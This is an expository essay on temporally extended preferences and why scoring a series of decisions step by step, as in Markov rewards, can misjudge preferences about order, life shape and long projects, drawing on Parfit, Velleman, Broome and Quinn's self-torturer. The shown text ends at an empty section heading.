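# Temporally extended preferences and the limits of judging satisfaction decision by decision

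## What a temporally extended preference is, and what scoring each decision assumes

A temporally extended preference is a preference about how a stretch of time goes as a whole, or about how several moments in it fit together. People have such preferences about the order in which things happen, whether their lives are getting better or worse, and whether they finish what they began. The topic belongs mainly to decision theory, the study of how to choose well given what one wants. It matters there because a common way of judging a series of decisions, scoring each one separately and adding up the scores, gives the wrong answer for some temporally extended preferences.

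Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, imagine one diner who wants dessert after the main course and another who wants dessert first. Suppose each diner marks each dish out of ten, regardless of when it was served, and both give the main course 7 and the dessert 8. Each diner's total is 15 whichever dish came first, so the marks don't show which diner got the meal they wanted. Different marks wouldn't help, because a sum is the same in any order. To find out who is satisfied, one has to know the order in which the dishes were served.

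The meal is an example of a larger problem that Klassen and colleagues discuss in a short position paper, which offers a framework but no experiments. They ask how to evaluate an AI system that makes decisions over time for several stakeholders, meaning people or groups whom the decisions affect and whose preferences may conflict. The same question applies equally to a family cook or a health ministry.

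### Adding up steps

Most of the formal work borrows its vocabulary from the Markov decision process, a standard model of choice over time. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment. An *action* is what the decision-maker does there. A *trajectory* is the whole alternating sequence of states and actions over the period under judgement:

$$\tau = s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \ldots, s_T, a_T, s_{T+1}$$

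A *step score* is a number for one decision and its immediate result. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error from numerical feedback, the usual word is "reward". A step score is a *Markov reward* if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, written $R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) describe the intuition behind it as immediate worth, like the price of a solar panel. In the restaurant, the state might be "hungry, cake on the table", the action "eat the cake", and the next state "less hungry, empty plate". An earlier plate of lasagne affects the score only if the state description includes it.

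Step-by-step evaluation then judges the trajectory by a sum:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, the number by which value is multiplied for each period of delay. With $\gamma = 1$, the formula simply adds the values. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a mark of 8 counts as 7.2 if earned at the second step and about 6.5 if earned at the third. When several people have a stake, *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) uses a separate sum for each person, since the same step can be worth different amounts to different people.

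Discounting does make order matter, but it always favours having the better-liked dish first. On the marks above, with $\gamma = 0.9$, dessert first comes to $8 + 0.9 \times 7 = 14.3$ and main course first to $7 + 0.9 \times 8 = 14.2$. Dessert first therefore ranks higher for both diners, including the one who wants her dessert last.

Economists have used the same formula since 1937, when Paul Samuelson proposed the discounted-utility model. He multiplied the value of what happens $k$ periods from now by $(1/(1+\rho))^k$, where $\rho$ is the discount rate, so a rate of 5 percent a year corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.95. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, write that the model quickly became standard, even though Samuelson himself called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximize discounted utility. They attribute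 its success largely to its simplicity and its similarity to the compound-interest formula.

Frederick and colleagues also identify two distinct assumptions in the model. One concerns consumption. The model implies that a person's choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight should not depend on whether they had Italian last night or expect to have it tomorrow. This is an assumption of *separability over time*, which means that the ranking of what happens in some periods does not depend on what happens in the others. Hardly anyone believes this is true of dinners. Samuelson himself remarked that yesterday's wine could be expected to affect today's choice between wine and milk.

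The model's other assumption is that only the discounted total of well-being across periods matters, so it cannot represent a preference for steady well-being over sharp ups and downs with the same total. Frederick and colleagues note that economists have rarely discussed or challenged this assumption.

Better measurement can deal with some violations of the first assumption and with none of the second. A person tired of pasta will give tonight's pasta a low mark, and in that way last night's dinner has already found its way into tonight's score. But somebody who cares about the shape of her month can report each day's well-being with perfect accuracy, and the undiscounted total will still be the same for a smooth month and a bumpy one. (The diner could of course mark the cake down because it came too early. She would then be scoring the cake in the light of what had or hadn't come before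 it, and her marks would no longer be marks for the dish by itself.)

### Four things that are easy to confuse

Several quite different ideas go under names like "temporal preference", and the literature doesn't always hold them apart.

A temporally extended preference is a preference about a whole period. For example, someone might promise in March to help a friend move house in June. Carrying boxes on the day looks the same whether or not she promised, but it counts as keeping her word only because she promised in March. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the desire to keep a promise as an example of a time-extended preference, along with the value of narrative coherence.

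A temporally extended preference is different from a preference that changes during the period. Suppose a woman buys a year's pass to a climbing hall in January because she wants to climb every week, but by April she would rather swim. The diner who wants dessert last can seem to change her mind too, since she pushes the cake away at seven and asks for it at eight. But at both hours she would give the same answer about how she wants the whole evening to go, while the climber's answer about her year has changed. Only the climber's case raises the question of whether January's wishes or April's should count. That question has its own literature, including *Preference Change*, in which Strohmaier and Messerli discuss how one can choose rationally when one's preferences might change.

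The formal models differ too, although less than one might expect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) replaces the single reward function with a family of them, so the same step can get different scores depending on what the person wants at the time. Klassen and colleagues note that this model resembles a reward machine, a small automaton that records relevant past events and bases rewards on them. In both models, something besides the visible situation carries over from step to step. Habits are hard to classify as either changing preferences or temporally extended ones. A man who has drunk coffee every morning for a year wants tomorrow's cup more than he otherwise would. That sounds like a change of taste, but Frederick and colleagues think it better to treat such cases as dependence between periods.

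The terminology is most confusing around impatience. An everyday example of impatience is taking \$100 now over \$110 tomorrow. If value is proportional to dollars and nothing else affects the choice, it implies a discount factor below about 0.91 a day. Frederick and colleagues reserve the term "time preference" for preferring immediate utility over delayed utility, and they separate it from other reasons to care less about the future, such as uncertainty. *Measuring Time Preferences*, a later review in the same journal, defines time preferences as preferences over intertemporal trade-offs. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses "temporal preference" for the degree to which an agent values outcomes differently depending on when they occur. Klassen and colleagues use nearly the same phrase for something different, preferences about how things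 unfold. A discounted sum handles simple impatience by design, through its discount factor.

Even the meal example is open to this confusion. On the poster for the paper, Klassen and colleagues give the second diner the line "Dessert now!", but an impatient person with no views about the order of courses could say the same. Offering her a choice of two evenings could show which she is. On the first, the main course comes at 6:45 and dessert at 7:00. On the second, dessert comes at 8:00 and the main course at 8:30. She would choose the first if she only wants dessert soon, and the second if she wants dessert before the main course.

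Questions of fairness among people served at different times can arise even when nobody has an unusual preference. Alamdari and colleagues use the example of three children and 24 doughnuts, handed out one at a time. Each child simply likes doughnuts. The doughnuts disappear almost immediately, so a judge of fairness can't tell from the room afterward who got how many and has to count back through the history. The judge's standard extends over time, even though the children's preferences don't have to.

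The same authors show that a distribution may be unfair even when its final totals are fair. Suppose two countries are to share 80,000 vaccine doses. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months and then 20,000 a month to country B for two months. Another sends 10,000 a month to each for four months. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses, but halfway through the first, A has all of its doses and B has none. If early doses save lives, B can reasonably object to the first plan even though the final totals are equal. Klassen and colleagues extend this concern from goods to values with *temporal pluralism*, in which a system reflects different stakeholders' values at different times.

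These can all occur together. A group may take turns while its members also care about the order of events, and some of them may change their minds halfway through. But a remedy for one seldom fixes the rest. Updating a person's tastes doesn't address a promise, for example, and lowering the discount factor doesn't help in the case of the children. Citations can also blur the differences. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) cites the Klassen paper as being about stakeholders whose values shift over time, but that is one of three aspects the Klassen paper separates, and the meal example belongs to a different one.

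### How far the claim goes

Many preferences can be scored one step at a time. For example, a driver who wants the cheapest route can compare routes by adding up the fuel cost of each leg. Abel and colleagues studied three ways of specifying what one wants from an agent and found that Markov rewards can express many such tasks, but that each of the three ways also allows tasks that no Markov reward can capture. So some preferences can't be scored step by step unless the score takes account of the past.

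One of two ways to account for the past is to enlarge the state. If the description of the table includes the line "main course eaten: yes or no", a Markov reward can score dessert high when the line reads yes and low when it reads no, so a sum of rewards can again express the first diner's preference. A reward machine keeps this record for the meal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore make their objection conditional. A sum of step rewards requires each state to already contain all the historically relevant information, and without careful design such rewards "cannot easily express" preferences like keeping a promise. Whether a preference is Markov therefore depends partly on how someone chose to describe the world.

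The other way is to drop the restriction and let the score depend on the history directly, which makes it a *non-Markovian reward*. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out that this always works for anyone whose preferences satisfy the standard von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of expected-utility theory. Such a person's preferences yield a number $u(h)$ for every history $h$. The score for the next step $t$ can then simply be the change that the step makes:

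$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

where $h \cdot t$ is the history with the step added to it.

Suppose the diner who wants dessert last values no dinner at 0, the main course alone at 7, dessert alone at 8, main course then dessert at 20, and dessert then main course at 10. Dessert's score is $20 - 7 = 13$ when it follows the main course and 8 when it comes first. The main course's score is 7 when it comes first and $10 - 8 = 2$ when it comes second. Each evening's scores add up to the right total, 20 or 10, because the score for the same course depends on when it is eaten.

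Knowing that a preference can be represented by some score over whole histories is not very informative, though. Bowling and colleagues note that such a score in general requires a complete memory of the history, and that an agent with limited resources may be unable to compute it. The number of possible histories also grows exponentially with length. A six-course meal with ten possible dishes at each course can go a million ways. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a problem of evidence. If any function of the whole sequence is allowed, then a shopper's buying ten apples and then two oranges is equally consistent with her liking apples better and with her assigning a utility of one to exactly that sequence of purchases. It is more useful to know how much of the past the score has to include, and what goes wrong when someone leaves that part out.

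Different kinds of evidence support different claims here. A philosophical argument can give reasons to think it makes sense to care about order or completion, and a theorem can establish exactly which preferences a sum of step scores represents, but researchers need experiments to find out whether people actually care about order or completion. They can use simulations to measure what a step-by-step scorer loses in a world they built, and they can observe the AI systems people train and use to check whether similar failures occur there.

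## Arguments from the value of a whole life

Philosophers reached this problem through the study of well-being, or how well things go for a person. If a good life is just one with many good moments and few bad ones, we can judge each moment separately and add up the results, as step-by-step evaluation does with decisions. Two well-known arguments describe lives for which this method seems to give the wrong answer, each in a different way.

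### Getting what one wants every morning

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considers theories on which a life goes better the more it fulfils the person's desires about it. A *summative* theory counts all of those desires. It adds to a life's total for each fulfilled desire and subtracts for each unfulfilled one, by more when the desire is stronger, and the best life has the highest total. A *global* theory counts only preferences about a whole life, or about some part of a life considered as a whole. Wanting a cigarette now is a local desire, while wanting to live as a non-smoker is a global one. Global preferences are temporally extended preferences about one's own life.

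Parfit imagines making an offer to someone who believes a summative theory. He will inject her with an addictive drug, and from then on she will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire isn't unpleasant in itself, but it becomes very painful if she doesn't satisfy it within an hour. He will keep her amply supplied. The injection gives her no pleasure, and the rest of her day will go on as before. She would rather not become an addict and would always regret becoming one, but these feelings are much weaker than the morning craving.

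Suppose her daily craving has a strength of 10 and her wish to be free of the drug a strength of 3. Even if we subtract the unfulfilled wish every day, each day of addiction adds $10 - 3 = 7$ to her total, or 2,555 in a year. A summative theory therefore implies that the injection benefited her greatly. Parfit finds this implausible, and it is hard to disagree, since she has gained only a series of wants and the means of getting rid of them.

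Parfit argues that we can't fix the sum by leaving out desires that the person would prefer not to have. People in great pain strongly want it to stop, and would prefer not to have that desire. If the desire didn't count, their pain couldn't be bad for them. His solution is to count only global preferences and ignore the morning cravings, since the woman already took them into account when she decided that she didn't want an addict's life.

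The case counts against only some step scores. A scorer could subtract 20 for every day the woman is addicted, and her total would then fall, as she would want. That score would be a Markov reward, because whether she is addicted is part of her present state. But nobody could arrive at the 20 by measuring how strongly she wants things each day and whether she gets them, so it has to come from her preference about her life as a whole.

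Parfit's other case is harder to fix by choosing better scores. A person could have either fifty years of extremely good life or an indefinitely long life that is always barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If a wonderful year scores 100 and a drab one scores 1, the fifty years total 5,000, and the drab life passes that total in its 5,001st year. Making the drab score smaller only postpones this. Parfit doesn't believe the long life is better, and he thinks he would probably globally prefer the fifty years whichever life he had. Temkin (2008), in *Aggregation Within Lives*, similarly suggests that principles opposed to simple adding, familiar from trade-offs between people, sometimes apply within one life.

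A discount factor would prevent this result. With a factor of 0.99 per year, the drab life can never total more than 100, however long it lasts, while the fifty good years total about 3,950. But the discount works by making distant years count for almost nothing, which is hardly the reason anyone would choose the fifty good years.

The verdict on the addict assumes that she prefers life without the drug both before and after the injection. Parfit wants to consider the preferences a person would have in each alternative open to her, and to favour the alternative that would fulfil the strongest. So a drug that also made her passionately glad to be an addict might lead a global theory to recommend the injection too. Global preferences can outweigh a craving, but they give a clear answer only if the drug does not change them.

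### Two lives with the same total

In the addiction case, the worse life has the higher total. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman (1991) compares two lives whose totals are equal because every moment in one has an equally good or bad counterpart in the other. One life starts with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, and after years of setbacks reaches success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other starts with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, followed by a disastrous midlife and a miserable old age. Velleman thinks most people would still judge the life that improves to be better. He doesn't commit himself to that judgement, and his argument requires only that it be reasonable, since additivity would rule it out in advance.

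*Well-Being and Time* contains no numbers, but *It's Not the Slope that Matters*, a later paper that argues against the importance of a life's shape, gives the stages of a life the values 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20. These add up to 52 whether the life rises or falls. With a discount factor of 0.9 per stage, the falling life comes out ahead, with 46.6 against 38.7 for the rising one. Discounting therefore makes the sum worse here, although it solved the problem of the endless drab life.

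Velleman doubts that people prefer the rising life because they assume that misery at seventy is worse than misery at seven, which would make the totals unequal. Asked for their reason, he thinks, they would more likely say that it is better for a life to improve than to decline. He also points out that on the additive view every happy year of childhood permanently raises the lowest value to which the life could fall, yet nobody finishes the opening chapters of a biography thinking that fifteen happy years have already guaranteed the subject's life some minimum value. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because fifteen good years might well add to a life's total value and still be outweighed by a bad enough middle age.

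Up to this point it might seem that Velleman just wants to give later moments more weight. The philosopher Michael Slote had proposed something like that. If $w_t$ is a person's well-being in period $t$ and $\omega_t$ the importance of that period, the value of the life would be

$$W = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \omega_t\, w_t$$

With weights of 1 to 5 for the five stages above, the rising life scores 202 and the falling one 110. But Velleman thinks this weighting gives the wrong reason for preferring the rising life. He suspects that a politician offered ten years of success, in either his thirties or his fifties, would be indifferent if he knew nothing else about his life. The politician would start to care if he learned that the later success would come at the end of a slow climb, or that the earlier one would come just before a collapse.

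Knowing that a life improved is not enough to judge its value as a whole. Suppose a politician's years of struggle end either in an election victory or in a lottery win that lets him retire young. His well-being could follow the same curve in both cases, but the victory would reward his struggle, while the lottery win would make it unnecessary.

Velleman makes the same point about learning from misfortune. If only the total mattered, it would make no difference whether someone learned from a personal tragedy or got an equally valuable lesson elsewhere, and a person urged to learn from her tragedy could sensibly reply that she would rather read a book. But people think it matters that she learn from the tragedy itself. Velleman's explanation is that learning from it changes what it amounts to in the story of her life, so that it is no longer a total loss, even though it hurt just as much at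 the time.

Velleman's last example is a marriage that is troubled for ten years. In one version it ends in divorce and the person soon remarries happily, and in the other the marriage itself becomes happy. Velleman supposes that each day is as good in one version as in the other, and he still prefers the version in which the effort put into the marriage pays off. Fulfilled desires don't seem to explain this preference, because Velleman would keep it even if the unhappy spouse had an equally strong but idle wish to start again with someone else. Each ending would then fulfil one old desire and frustrate another.

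If he is right, lives with the same numbers $w_1, \ldots, w_T$ can differ in value, so no formula applied to those numbers gives the value of a life, however it treats their order. This is a much stronger claim than that order matters. Anyone judging a trajectory by it would need to know what happened and how one event led to another, in addition to how satisfied each stakeholder was at each step.

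### Adding up as the default

In *How to value a person's life*, Broome (2022) proposes adding up well-being over time as a "default theory", which people should give up only for a good reason. He doesn't insist that it is correct. He accepts that it may be better for a life to improve, that the end or the beginning may matter most, and that a high peak or a steady level of well-being may be good. He proposes a default because he knows of few theoretical arguments that would settle the matter.

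The case for this default is stronger than its modest wording suggests. The rival ideas conflict, since a steady life has no high peak, and each looks attractive in some example. Someone who gives up the sum has to choose among them and then say how much well-being a better shape is worth. Meanwhile, a health service has to decide which treatments to buy. Health economists have long added up quality-adjusted years of life, and the sum gives them a definite answer about the benefit of extending a life, which is the well-being in the extra years. But this is a reason to use the sum while the question about the two lives remains open, and it does not help answer that question.

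One can add up well-being within a life without judging each moment separately for a whole population, which would require a kind of separability over time. Broome rejects this separability in *The value of living longer*, using an example of two possible states of a country. In both, two people are alive at every moment and everyone is equally well off, but in one people live twice as long. Since the two states don't differ at any single moment, they would have to be equally good if one could value each time on its own and then combine the results. Broome thinks that is surely wrong.

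Broome's book *Weighing Lives* (2004) shows how these positions fit together. According to Cullity's (2005) review, Broome adds up the well-being in each life, then counts only the amount by which each life exceeds a neutral level, at which adding a person makes things neither better nor worse. Suppose each year of life is worth 1 and the neutral level is 20. Two people who live for eighty years give $2 \times (80 - 20) = 120$. Four people who live for forty years give $4 \times (40 - 20) = 80$, although both groups live 160 years in all. So it matters whose lives the good moments belong to, even if the well-being in each life is simply the sum of its moments.

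### Putting the value back into the moments

A defender of addition can also accept that the rescued marriage makes for a better life, and then look for the missing value in particular moments. Broome calls this kind of move "dispersion" and considers it pointless unless one can show that the pieces of value really belong where one has put them. Anyone who already knows what a whole is worth can divide that value into pieces that add up to it. For example, the history-dependent step scores of Bowling and colleagues always add up correctly, but calculating them requires already knowing the value of every history.

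The extra value could belong to earlier moments in the life. Cullity reports that in *Weighing Lives* Broome allows for "backwards causation" of well-being, in which finishing a project may mean that the work was good for the person all along. Cullity applies this to Nelson Mandela, whose life he thinks was better for Mandela because of the way Mandela triumphed over adversity. On this account, being sent to prison on Robben Island made Mandela better off at the time, which Cullity finds hard to accept. The account also makes the value of the moments depend on the value of the life, which the moments were supposed to determine. Velleman raises a similar difficulty about failure. People don't think that someone who dies in the middle of ambitious work fared worse and worse toward the end just because he kept acquiring ambitions that would come to nothing.

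Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, put the value later, which works better. Atomism, as Raibley, in *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being*, explains the term, is the view that one can understand something wholly through its parts and their intrinsic properties. For Hersch and Weltman, the well-being of a life is the sum of the well-being at its moments, and well-being at a moment depends on three things:

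$$W = \sum_{t} w_t, \qquad w_t = f(d_t, r_t, e_t)$$

Here $d_t$ is what the moment contributes by itself, $r_t$ what it contributes in light of the past, and $e_t$ what it contributes in light of expectations about the future. Their main example is a Nobel Prize. The winner may have been anxious beforehand, numb with surprise on the day and too modest to enjoy it afterwards, so the prize brings her very little pleasure. But from the day she receives it, her years of work make it valuable to her at each moment, whether or not she thinks about them.

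On this view, Mandela's prison years can stay as bad as they were, and the years after them are better because of what came before them. Defenders of the view can also reply that the happy days of the rescued marriage are better than those of the second marriage, even if they feel the same, so the two lives never had equal totals.

This view may no longer count as atomism, since it makes the value of a moment depend on other moments. Hersch and Weltman answer that having a certain past is a present fact about a person. By that standard, having come after the main course is also a present fact about a dessert. They leave more specific theories of well-being to settle which facts about the past count and how much. So Broome's condition still applies, because someone has to show that the later days are better. But an evaluator who accepts Hersch and Weltman's view needs to know the history as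 much as one who accepts Velleman's.

*It's Not the Slope that Matters* instead explains away the appeal of the rising life. The paper imagines two versions of Benjamin Button, the F. Scott Fitzgerald character who is born old and grows younger. One ages forwards and the other backwards, and their well-being runs through the same values in opposite orders. At any moment it is reasonable to want good things ahead, to want the bad things over with, and to want as good a life as one can get. All of these wishes favour the rising life from the inside, but none of them is about slope. For example, if Button's fortunes turn upward halfway through a decline, his wish for a better future comes true even though his life is V-shaped rather than rising throughout.

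The paper also describes a genie who offers to replace five past years of suffering with five years of happiness. It would be strange to refuse on the grounds that the change would spoil an upward slope. That is right, but the offer adds five years' worth of happiness, so it shows only that slope doesn't outweigh a large gain in total well-being. The philosopher Joshua Glasgow, whose view the paper criticizes, can accept this. He thinks that gains are good and losses bad in themselves, but suggests that the value of a slope may always be smaller than the difference in well-being between its two ends.

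Neither Velleman nor Dorsey (2015) relies much on the slope. *The Significance of a Life's Shape* uses projects to explain why a life's shape seems to matter. Lives that rise are often ones in which long efforts succeed, and Dorsey locates the value in the relation between the effort and the success. Hersch and Weltman quote him as saying that some elements of well-being "cannot be locked down to an individual moment". Yet according to *It's Not the Slope that Matters*, he also thinks that someone who cares about shape can still treat the value of a life as the sum of the values of its moments. That paper agrees with James Brown, who replied in 2019 that those who simply add up moments can't account for shape.

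Bramble (2018), in *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*, argues for the more radical position that only whole lives go well or badly for people, so there are no amounts of well-being at particular times to add up. On this view, someone who calls her twenties the best years of her life isn't literally reporting an amount of well-being that she had then. If so, Velleman's two lives can't have equal totals of well-being, because neither has a total. Step scores would have to measure something else, such as pleasure or income, and a further argument would have to connect that to how well the life went.

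### What follows for preferences

Philosophers haven't settled whether well-being is additive over time, but the case for taking temporally extended preferences seriously doesn't depend on the answer. A violinist could fully accept Broome's default theory, agree that a career that peaks at thirty would be exactly as good for her as one that peaks at sixty, and still want the later peak. Her view is consistent because people can want things that do them no good. In Parfit's example, a man meets a stranger with a fatal disease and strongly wants him to recover. The stranger recovers, but the man never hears of it. He got what he wanted, though it would be odd to say that his own life went better as a result. The violinist's total well-being would be the same in either career, so we couldn't tell from it whether she got the one she wanted.

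*It's Not the Slope that Matters* takes an argument from Fred Feldman, who defends hedonism, the view that well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. If people notice that their lives are improving and enjoy it, that pleasure already counts toward their well-being. If they never notice, it is implausible that the improvement made their lives go any better. This is a good argument about well-being, at least for anyone who thinks it depends only on experience. It doesn't work for preferences, because a preference can go unsatisfied without the person finding out. A woman who wants her friends to be honest with her doesn't get what she wants if they deceive her successfully.

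Under what Parfit calls the Success Theory, well-being depends on preference, because a life goes well when it fulfils the person's desires about it. In the global version, the later peak may be better for the violinist because she prefers it. Adding up how good each year would be while ignoring that preference would then miss part of her well-being too.

A claim about what makes a life good does not establish what a particular person wants. Even if Velleman is right that the shape of a life affects its value, some people may not care what shape their lives take, and an evaluator who gave them a lower rating because their lives got worse over time would be holding them to someone else's idea of a good life. Surveys and experiments can investigate how many people do care, and some have found that people prefer sequences that improve. An evaluator could also misjudge people with unusual preferences.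 Parfit recalls a man imagined by John Rawls who wants to spend his life counting the blades of grass in different lawns, although he could be doing important mathematics. An evaluator can doubt that this is the best life for him and still easily tell whether he is getting the life he wants.

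## Arguments from long projects and repeated small choices

One could find out whether the man who counts blades of grass is getting the life he wants by checking on him on almost any afternoon. That method fails for people who get what they want every week for years and end up in a situation they never wanted. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, describes a mild example. He passes a doughnut shop on the way to his train. However many doughnuts he has already eaten, one more would please him and make practically no difference to his weight, his health or his bank account. But if he bought one every time he passed, the pleasure wouldn't be worth the combined effects.

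Philosophers call this a *dynamic choice problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007, last revised 2025) defines it as a series of choices that serves a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well. These cases need no theory of what makes a life good, unlike the arguments about whole lives, because the person himself would reject the outcome.

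### A thousand advances

In the best-known case, from *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) imagines a man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1000. At the start of each week he may compare different settings. The dial then returns to its previous position, and he either stays there or advances by one. Each advance pays \$10,000, and he may never go back. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but he can easily feel it between distant ones. At 1000 he would be in so much pain that he would gladly return all the money to switch the device off. White adds that the pain at any moment needn't be especially intense to ruin his life, since it would never stop.

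Suppose a researcher surveys him after every advance, asking whether he prefers his new setting to last week's. He feels no worse and has another \$10,000, so he says yes. After a thousand weeks, a little over nineteen years, he has approved every advance and has \$10 million that he would give back at once. If each approval counts as 1, the thousand advances score 1,000 and never having touched the dial scores 0, yet the man would prefer never to have touched it.

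Different marks wouldn't help, as long as they agree with his answers. Let $v(n)$ be the value of stopping at setting $n$. His weekly answers require

$$v(0) < v(1) < v(2) < \cdots < v(1000)$$

and his view of the whole business requires $v(1000) < v(0)$. No numbers can do both, since a quantity that rises a thousand times can't finish below where it started. This is worse than the trouble with the two diners. Their preferences could be scored once the scorer kept track of what had already been served. The history-dependent scores of Bowling and colleagues work for anyone whose preferences satisfy the standard axioms, but those axioms require *transitivity*, which means that someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. The self-torturer's preferences run in a loop, so even a complete record of his past won't yield scores that match all of them.

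One response is to fault the preferences, since people with looping preferences are easy to exploit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Alex, who prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each trade up. He starts with computer C and \$100, trades three times, and ends with computer C and \$97. But Portmore reports in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* that Quinn thought it no use telling the self-torturer to get better preferences, because the self-torturer wants to know what to do with the ones he has.

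A more interesting response is that the self-torturer misdescribes his situation. Tenenbaum and Raffman's *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* discusses a proposal by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, who give him a trial period in which he tries the settings many times in different orders and describes the pain each time. He might call one setting "slightly painful" on 96.3 percent of trials and the next one on 96 percent. Since the bottom and the top of the dial feel different, some neighbouring settings have to differ in this way. Each such step therefore adds a little expected pain, and eventually \$10,000 is no longer enough to make up for it. In effect, Arntzenius and McCarthy replace the weekly comparison with a more sensitive measurement, under which the sum of step scores can rise for a while and then fall.

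This would be the obvious repair for anyone who has to run a survey, but it has the odd consequence that there is an exact setting on the dial at which the self-torturer ought to refuse the money, even if nobody would ever make him another offer. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine Barry, whose chronic back pain matches a late setting on the dial. A scientist offers him \$100,000 for a single injection that will make his back worse by an amount he can't detect. Surely Barry may take it. Tenenbaum and Raffman's requirement of *non-segmentation* is that the self-torturer must stop before the end of the series but may accept any one of the offers if it comes alone.

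Their amnesiac self-torturer faces the same offers, but each week he has forgotten the earlier ones, thinks his pain comes from an accidental injury and has no reason to expect another offer. He takes the money every time and finishes at 1000. He and the original self-torturer make the same thousand choices, with the same immediate results, and fare equally badly. Yet only the man who knew what he was doing seems irrational. Scoring each choice by its immediate result can't distinguish the two men unless the score also takes account of what each knew about the rest of the series.

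The puzzle can arise even when pain doesn't build up. Tenenbaum and Raffman also consider a smoker for whom each cigarette carries a small, independent chance of causing cancer. If that chance were one in 100,000, someone who smoked twenty a day for forty years would smoke 292,000 cigarettes and have about a 95 percent chance of cancer. Suppose each cigarette gives pleasure worth 1 and cancer does harm worth 400,000. A lifetime of smoking then brings 292,000 in pleasure against an expected loss of about 378,000, and the first cigarette brings 1 against an expected loss of 4. A scorer who counts the risk therefore condemns the single cigarette as well as the habit, so the two judgments don't conflict.

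To be consistent in this way, the scorer must also fault a person who smokes a few cigarettes and then gives up for good. Tenenbaum and Raffman think such a person may be perfectly reasonable. They point out that the scorer's reasoning also applies to someone who drives slightly too fast because she is late for a meeting. On the standard theory, if she wouldn't accept the risk of doing so every time, she shouldn't do it once. Some people will accept that conclusion about cigarettes, but it is harder to accept about every small risk in ordinary life.

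### Writing a book

Few people wear electrical devices for money, but many have what Tenenbaum and Raffman call a *vague project*, one that has no definite point of completion. They use the example of writing a book. What counts as a good enough book is vague, and so is how long it may reasonably take. They list five features of the project:

1. Finishing it takes many separate actions.
2. For each of those actions, the writer would still have finished the book if she had skipped it.
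3. On many occasions when she works, there is something else she would rather do, given how unlikely it is that working just then will make a difference.
4. If she had done the other thing every time she preferred it, she would not have written the book.
5. She would rather work at every opportunity than not write the book at all.

They admit that the fifth is stronger than they need, since a life of writing at every possible moment might be miserable.

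No single hour of work is sufficient for the book, obviously. It's less obvious that none is necessary. Tenenbaum and Raffman compare the book with buying milk on the way home, past seven shops that sell it. The shopper can skip any of the first six, but if she has skipped them all, she has to stop at the seventh. The writer never comes to a seventh shop. However much or little she has done, one more hour with the newspaper won't turn a book she would have finished into one she won't. (A publisher's deadline can create something like a seventh shop, which may be one reason writers find deadlines useful.)

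A scorer could still try to credit each hour with its share of the book's value. Suppose the book is worth 3,000 to her and takes about 1,500 hours, so each hour's share is 2. If an hour with the newspaper is worth 1, she was wrong every time she preferred the newspaper. If it is worth 3, and she never tires of it, then 1,500 hours with the newspaper are worth 4,500 and she was wrong to want the book. Either way, the scorer has to reject one of her preferences, although both seem sensible. The scorer can avoid this by scoring only the finished book. That score can correctly record whether she got what she wanted, but it is a judgement of the whole project, recorded at the last step.

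Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine the writer looking back on a Sunday when she put down the newspaper at four o'clock and went back to work. She now knows that she could have read another article and still finished the book. She is unlikely to regret having worked, and they see nothing irrational in that. An evaluator who gave that hour no credit because it made no difference would have to give her other hours no credit either, even though together they produced the book.

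### Abraham at the foot of the mountain

A series of choices can go wrong in as few as two steps, even when nothing in it is vague. Broome's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, depends on *incommensurable* options, where neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. One test for this is to improve one option slightly. Kay can't rank a six-day beach holiday with her children against a two-month course in oil painting. If the two were equally good, adding a seventh day would make the holiday better than the course, but she still can't rank them.

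In Broome's example, God tells Abraham to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him. Broome assumes that obeying God and saving Isaac are such different values that neither option is better, so Abraham may reasonably set out. At the foot of the mountain he faces the same choice, and he may reasonably turn back. But by then he has badly damaged the trust between father and son, so his two defensible decisions lead to a worse outcome than if he had never left home.

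The same thing could happen to a woman who can't decide between her home town and a new life abroad. She sells her flat and emigrates, then comes home a year later with no flat and no job. Each move may have been reasonable when she made it. The problem with the pair only shows when we compare her position now with where she would be if she had never left, and that option was already gone when she decided whether to return.

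By setting out and then turning back, Abraham brought about an outcome worse than staying at home. Going on up the mountain would have avoided that outcome, but he would have had to kill his son, which on Broome's assumptions would have been no better than turning back. So we can criticize the two decisions together without being able to say which one he should have changed.

### When to stop

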